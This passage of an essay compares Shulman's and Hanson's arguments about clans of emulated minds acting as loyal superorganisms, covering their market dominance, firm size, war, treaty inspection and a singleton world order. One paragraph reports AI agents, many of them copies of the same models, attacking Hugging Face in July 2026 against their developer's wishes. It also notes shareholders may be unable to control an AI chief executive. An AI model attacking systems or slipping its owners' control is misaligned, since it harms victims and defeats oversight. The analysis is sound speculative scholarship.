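Contracts look less adequate here than they did for checking drawings. Few people would agree to be one of a million copies if nearly all of them faced deletion and many faced madness first. Hanson instead objects that relying on a single template sacrifices specialised learning. Suppose a copy who specialises in either plumbing or electronics finishes 10 jobs a day in that trade, while a copy trained in both finishes only 8 a day in either. A rival that employs specialists would then get 25% more done.

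Hanson also doubts that operators could make people much more loyal without weakening something else, perhaps their mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. This is a reasonable warning, but human ancestors lived among relatives who shared only some of their genes, not among clones, and unlimited devotion to the group would often have done them more harm than good. Some people may therefore be able to become more devoted without becoming less able, and only experiments on emulations could show how many.

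### Loyalty in place of contracts

Copies of an improved engineer are very profitable only while there are not too many of them. Suppose each copy runs on hardware that costs $1 an hour, and earns $3 an hour when one million are working but only $1 when three million are. The clan makes a profit of $2 million an hour in the first case and nothing in the second. But any copy who cares mainly about her own descendants has a reason to make a few more of them. If enough copies do so, the clan will have no profit left to pay for the next round of training.

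Software companies use patents and copyrights against a similar problem. Shulman thinks the law would have more trouble protecting improved emulations, because labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any program is today, making the temptation to copy illegally unprecedented. A superorganism with stable shared values could limit its own numbers without going to court.

Hanson answers that the clan would need property rights anyway, because even if its members didn't steal from one another, copies of other people could steal from them or enslave them. He argues that once courts and police exist to prevent this, applying the same rules within the clan would take little effort compared with keeping all its members loyal.

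This argument is convincing about theft between clans. Crime within a clan could be harder to deal with, since the thief knows her victim's habits and every suspect shares them. A court could make the whole clan pay instead of identifying the culprit, and Hanson expects the law to hold clans liable for their members' actions. But a liable clan has to watch its members, and loyal members need less watching. So property rights make loyalty less valuable, but still useful.

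### A small advantage when wages are low

In the last part of his economic argument, Shulman explains why even a small difference in productivity could matter. Suppose an emulated engineer earns $50 an hour and the hardware to run her costs $1 an hour. Anyone who runs another copy of her makes $49 an hour, so people keep copying her. As the number of copies grows, wages fall and demand for hardware pushes up its price. In a perfectly competitive market, this continues until an emulation earns just enough to pay for the hardware, bandwidth and other things she needs to keep running.

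Now suppose that there are one million machines, each running one emulation, and that a new superorganism occupies 1,000 of them. Its members do 5% more work per hour than anyone else. In each round, every group spends all its earnings on hardware for the next round, and the machines go to the highest bidders. The superorganism's 1,000 members earn as much as 1,050 ordinary emulations, so it gets almost 1,050 machines in the second round. After n rounds, the ratio of its machines to everyone else's is

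(1/999) × 1.05ⁿ

The table shows how long it would take to dominate the market with this advantage and with others.

| Advantage in productivity | Rounds to occupy half the machines | Rounds to occupy 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 695 | 1,156 |
| 5% | 142 | 236 |
| 50% | 18 | 29 |
| 300% (four times the output) | 5 | 9 |

If a round lasted a week, a superorganism with a 5% advantage would have half the machines in less than three years. By then the rent for a machine, measured in the work needed to pay it, would have risen by about 2.5%. An ordinary emulation who used to earn just enough to rent her machine could then pay for less than 98% of it. Running more slowly wouldn't help, because her earnings would fall along with her costs. She could survive if she owned hardware or other investments, so Shulman's warning applies to self-concerned emulations who depend on wages.

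By the same calculation, a superorganism loses market share if securing its members' loyalty reduces output more than their loyalty raises it. Suppose devotion makes members 5% more productive, but the superorganism uses 3% of its output to test them and loses another 4% because they all start from one template. Its output per machine is then 1.05 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.98 times that of its rivals, and its market share halves roughly every 31 rounds. Gains that rivals can match through contracts give it no advantage. A market like this would magnify almost any difference in productivity, but Shulman still has to show that the difference would favour superorganisms.

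A country might protect self-concerned workers by banning the practices that make superorganisms productive. Shulman doubts that such a ban could last unless other countries adopted it too. He suggests that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other, more tightly regulated, doubles every five, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a year. The more regulated country would then have to abandon its rules or accept that the other could overpower it.

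### Clans and teams in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's forecast also includes very large clans. *The Age of Em* describes many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, most of them copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. If there were a trillion, the average clan would have about a billion members. The typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed, and the economy might double every month. The period might last only a year or two in human time, but it would seem like several millennia to the emulations.

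Members of a clan in this world share an ancestor and trust their clan more than any other group. The clan looks after them, regulates their behaviour to protect its reputation, and can give each member advice drawn from the lives of millions of similar copies. If Bea is considering a career in pump design, her clan can tell her how the last 10,000 copies who tried it got on.

But most of her working life would revolve around a team, which would usually include people from other clans. Operators would typically copy the whole team at once, and its members would work, socialise and retire together. If one became depressed or lovesick, the operators might replace her with a version saved before the trouble began. Each copy would try to stand out as a loyal and able member of her team, while her clan advertised the qualities that all its copies shared.

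In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that employers would be careful not to rely too heavily on one clan of copies. Families cooperated closely in the farming era, but they favoured their relatives and discouraged them from moving to new places and jobs. Industrial societies weakened family clans because firms and cities needed people to move around and treat strangers fairly. Copy clans would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than families do, so Hanson expects firms and cities to watch them for nepotism.

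That concern applies mainly to firms that employ more than one clan, because in a company made up entirely of copies of one engineer, favouring the clan is the same as favouring the company. But such a company still has to use engineers as lawyers and salespeople, so Hanson's point about matching skills to jobs applies fully.

Some of Hanson's clans might count as superorganisms. A clan meets Shulman's definition if its short-lived spurs accept their end for the sake of the clan's aims, but not if they are only keeping to a deal. Shulman and Hanson could therefore predict much the same population, such as a billion mostly short-lived copies of one engineer, and still disagree about whether her clan would act as a unit.

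### What limits the size of a firm

Their disagreement resembles an older one about why some firms grow larger than others. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets work so well. His answer, in the words of the business school IMD, was that "Markets are expensive to use." A company that hired a new designer for every drawing would spend a lot of time finding people and agreeing terms. But managing employees also costs money, and tends to cost more as the firm grows. On Coase's account, a firm should grow until organising one more piece of work internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

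Suppose buying a dollar's worth of work from outsiders costs an extra 10 cents in searching, bargaining and checking. Organising it inside the firm costs an extra 2 cents, plus 1 cent for every 1,000 teams the firm already has. The firm stops growing at 8,000 teams, where both options cost an extra 10 cents. If copying workers halved the internal costs, the firm would grow to 18,000 teams. But if copying also halved the cost of using the market, the firm would stay at 8,000.

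The answer therefore depends on how much emulation would reduce the cost of managing a clan and the cost of hiring outsiders. Shared values would make a clan cheaper to manage. Outsiders would be cheaper to hire if terms were agreed before copying, or if copies could discuss a secret inside one of Hanson's safes without leaking it. Hanson expects firms to become larger and better coordinated, partly because managers could run faster than their staff and partly because clans could hold large financial stakes in the firms where their members worked. He does not expect any firm to take over the economy.

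How quickly the internal cost rises with size also matters. If organising each additional team always cost 2 cents, the firm in the example would never stop growing. Hanson thinks history suggests instead that the cost rises as groups get larger. A brain's parts share values more fully than the members of a family do, and a team is more united than a nation. But Shulman's superorganism has an advantage that no family or nation has had, because operators can test one saved state thoroughly and then make a billion copies without interviewing each one.

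That advantage lasts only until the copies diverge, so the best size for a clan would probably depend on how much the job requires its members to learn. Checking drawings or patrolling a street takes little new learning, so one template might staff those jobs for an entire country. Designing a reactor takes years of learning in dozens of specialities, so a large clan would have fewer advantages there. Hanson accepts that every range of tasks might have a "natural efficient scale of training", with copies of a single highly trained emulation doing all the tasks in it, and that these copies would coordinate somewhat better than strangers. But he sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on a larger scale.

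If emulations existed, economists could test much of this by comparing a clan with a firm of contracted strangers while increasing both from a thousand workers to a million. A superorganism would have good prospects if its costs per worker rose more slowly than the firm's and a lack of specialists did not reduce its output.

### Firms made of AI systems

Two recent works address similar questions about firms staffed by artificial intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) considers successors to today's language models that can do almost any human job, rather than brain emulations. Patel says he is only 25% sure his description is roughly right.

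Patel, like Shulman, starts with the copying of digital minds. A company could train one outstanding engineer at great expense and spread the cost across thousands of copies. It could also copy a small team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. Patel thinks employees would then no longer have aims that differed from the company's.

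Patel also offers a possible answer to Hanson's complaint that there may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned. In Patel's firm, a central system keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn, through written summaries, by exchanging internal representations, or by editing the numerical weights that store its knowledge. If this worked, a clan could have specialists without its members diverging permanently. Patel supports the idea by pointing to self-driving cars, which learn from the records of millions of drivers. But those records are all about driving, and combining a plumber's judgment with an electronics expert's could be much harder. It might be harder still in emulated brains, because they weren't designed to be merged.

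Patel's claim about employees' aims is also doubtful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included many copies of the same models, and they sometimes came into open conflict with each other. Even when they cooperated, they were not doing what OpenAI wanted. Copies can be loyal to each other without being loyal to their owner, and Patel expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling a chief executive who knows everything that happens in the company.

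Patel does not think that one company must absorb all the others. He borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. Suppose a clan makes its own steel, designs its own reactors and uses all the electricity itself. It has no rival's price to show that its steel costs twice what it should. If smaller companies still existed, one could notice the waste and undersell the clan.

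Branwen also suggests that the most successful companies can't fill the world with copies of themselves because they consist of people. An automated firm could copy its staff and routines together. Such firms would inherit their parents' traits far more exactly than companies do now, so selection could act on them much more effectively. The winners might be whole firms with many kinds of worker, rather than clans descended from one mind.

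*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, discusses how human-level AI systems might combine into something much more capable than any of them. It draws on List and Pettit's theory to suggest that a fully automated corporation could be a group agent with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its parts. The report describes two ways to organise such groups. In one, separate agents trade and compete, and prices coordinate them. In the other, a central planner directs agents that may all be copies of a single system. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AI chief executive might, almost literally, talk to every employee.

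Genewein and colleagues expect different situations to favour different arrangements. Human groups get much of their collective intelligence from members who know different things. They leave open how far a group of identical systems can achieve collective intelligence, which is the question most relevant to Shulman's argument. They observe that today's groups of AI agents often gain by working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial, since it may consist only of giving the same model different instructions. They also expect coordination to become harder as a group with fixed resources grows. These points fit Hanson's view better than Shulman's, although an emulation that had spent ten years learning to fix pumps would be a much more thorough specialist than a model with new instructions.

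### A war that one side could afford

Even if superorganisms had no advantage in business, they might have one in war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. In a society of self-concerned individuals, each person would face a 90% chance of death, so hardly anyone would want to attack. A superorganism would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could soon use resources taken from the enemy to replace the dead members on new hardware.

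Replacement might not take long. A population that has fallen to a tenth of its former size needs to double a little over three times to recover. If it could double every month, as Hanson expects an emulation economy to do, it would recover in less than four months.

Shared aims may matter less in this example than attitudes to survival. Hanson's emulations fear losing one copy much less than humans fear death. If their backups were safe in a distant bunker, they might be almost as willing to accept the losses, even without shared aims. The example also assumes the attacker knows its first strike will succeed. A clan that would sacrifice 90% of its members for its reactor should still hesitate if the war might destroy the reactor.

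This also suggests that to deter a superorganism, its enemies would have to threaten its saved states, its factories or whatever its members would die for, because threats to its population would not be enough. But if two superorganisms faced each other, each would know that the other might accept enormous losses to win. Both would have a strong reason to strike first, unless they could find a way to trust each other.

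### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman thinks copying could also make treaties easier to enforce. Countries often hesitate to admit foreign inspectors, who might be spies, and may not trust neutral inspectors, who could be bribed. In his proposal, each government consists of copies from its own superorganism, and the inspection team includes copies from both. Each side trusts its own inspectors because it has tested the mind state they were copied from.

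The inspectors would run inside a program that prevented anyone from tampering with them. Its code would be public so that both sides could check it. Every inspector would see all its sensor data and could raise the alarm independently. Apart from these alarms, the team could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes.

If inspectors were reset every week so that they couldn't carry away military secrets, they might never see enough to recognise a forbidden weapon that a country built over two years. They would need records of what earlier inspectors had found, but those records could contain the secrets that the resets were supposed to protect. The host country also controls the building and the electricity supply, and might feed the inspectors false pictures. Public code would not prevent that, so the two sides would have to trust the sensors as well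 as the minds.

If these problems could be solved, more countries could join, and the teams could search the whole world for breaches of the treaty. Shulman thinks this arrangement could eventually unite many superorganisms under a single authority.

### One power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy, and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A singleton's inhabitants could still pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

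A singleton might form without conquest. If all sufficiently advanced societies came to accept the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count the societies and their shared values together as an agency. This standard is looser than Pettit's, because societies with the same values might have no procedure for settling what they jointly believe. Bostrom also describes a moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than they treat people who don't follow it. Once enough people had adopted such a code and could detect violations, everyone else would have a selfish reason to adopt it too.

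Bostrom thinks life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually. He points to the long growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nations and international bodies. Hanson thinks the same history is evidence that groups can become somewhat larger, and that Shulman moves too quickly from there to a group covering a whole civilisation.

Shulman argues that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, because a government could fill its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one trusted mind. It could even assign a copy to watch each resident. Such a force could stop people from building terrible weapons or protect a liberal constitution, but it could also maintain a permanent tyranny. Rulers today depend on officials who may refuse an order, and their successors may have other ideas. A tyrant would have much less to fear from either if officials were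 restarted from the same file every week.

Bostrom likewise sees both benefits and dangers in singletons. A good one could end arms races, prevent any group from seizing nearly everything, and stop a wasteful race to colonise space. In Hanson's model of such a race, the colonists who spread fastest come to use almost all the resources they reach to spread further. But nobody could leave a bad singleton, and no other state could overtake it or offer a better example, as can happen today when a state goes wrong. Good surveillance might keep it in power for ever.

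### Work without enjoyment

One reason to accept this danger is that unrestrained competition could also have a terrible outcome. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which Shulman cites, Bostrom warned that competition between emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Minds that spent time on jokes and music might lose out to minds that only worked. Emulations might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the remaining system was productive but felt nothing.

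Low wages could bring this about even if nobody wanted it. Suppose operators find a change that makes an emulated engineer 1% more productive but stops her from enjoying anything. If one emulation in 1,000 has the change at the start, 99% will have it after 1,156 rounds. Shulman adds that in such a market, falling behind could leave a superorganism unable to pay for its hardware, so it would be under great pressure to adopt risky alterations, including some that might cause insanity or change its values.

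*The Age of Em* is much more cheerful. Hanson's emulations think and feel like humans. They work very hard for low pay, but they love their jobs and remember a lot of recent leisure, and being an emulation seems good to most of them. This is compatible with Bostrom's warning because Hanson describes minds still close to the human brains they came from, during a period that may last only a year or two, and he expects something even stranger to follow.

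Whether Bostrom's future would be as empty as it sounds depends on who can have interests. If only members can, an economy of workers without feelings would be good for nobody, however well its clans perform. If connected members formed a group with experiences of its own, the group might enjoy its existence even though its members could no longer enjoy theirs. But merged minds would also have to compete, and one that spent time enjoying itself could lose business to one that did not. If groups and members both have interests, a contented group could contain a trillion exhausted members, and we would have to consider both before calling that future good. If a group can have interests without experiences, an unfeeling clan's success might be good for the clan, but it would not replace the happiness that Bostrom feared losing.

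Customers would have no reason to care which of these futures they were in, because a correctly checked drawing is worth the same to them whether or not anyone enjoyed checking it. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could give up the extra 1% and keep the enjoyment. But Shulman points out that competition might give emulations quite inhuman values before they created a singleton. He therefore recommends selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, in the hope that the superorganisms and the singleton that grow from them will keep more of what humans care about.
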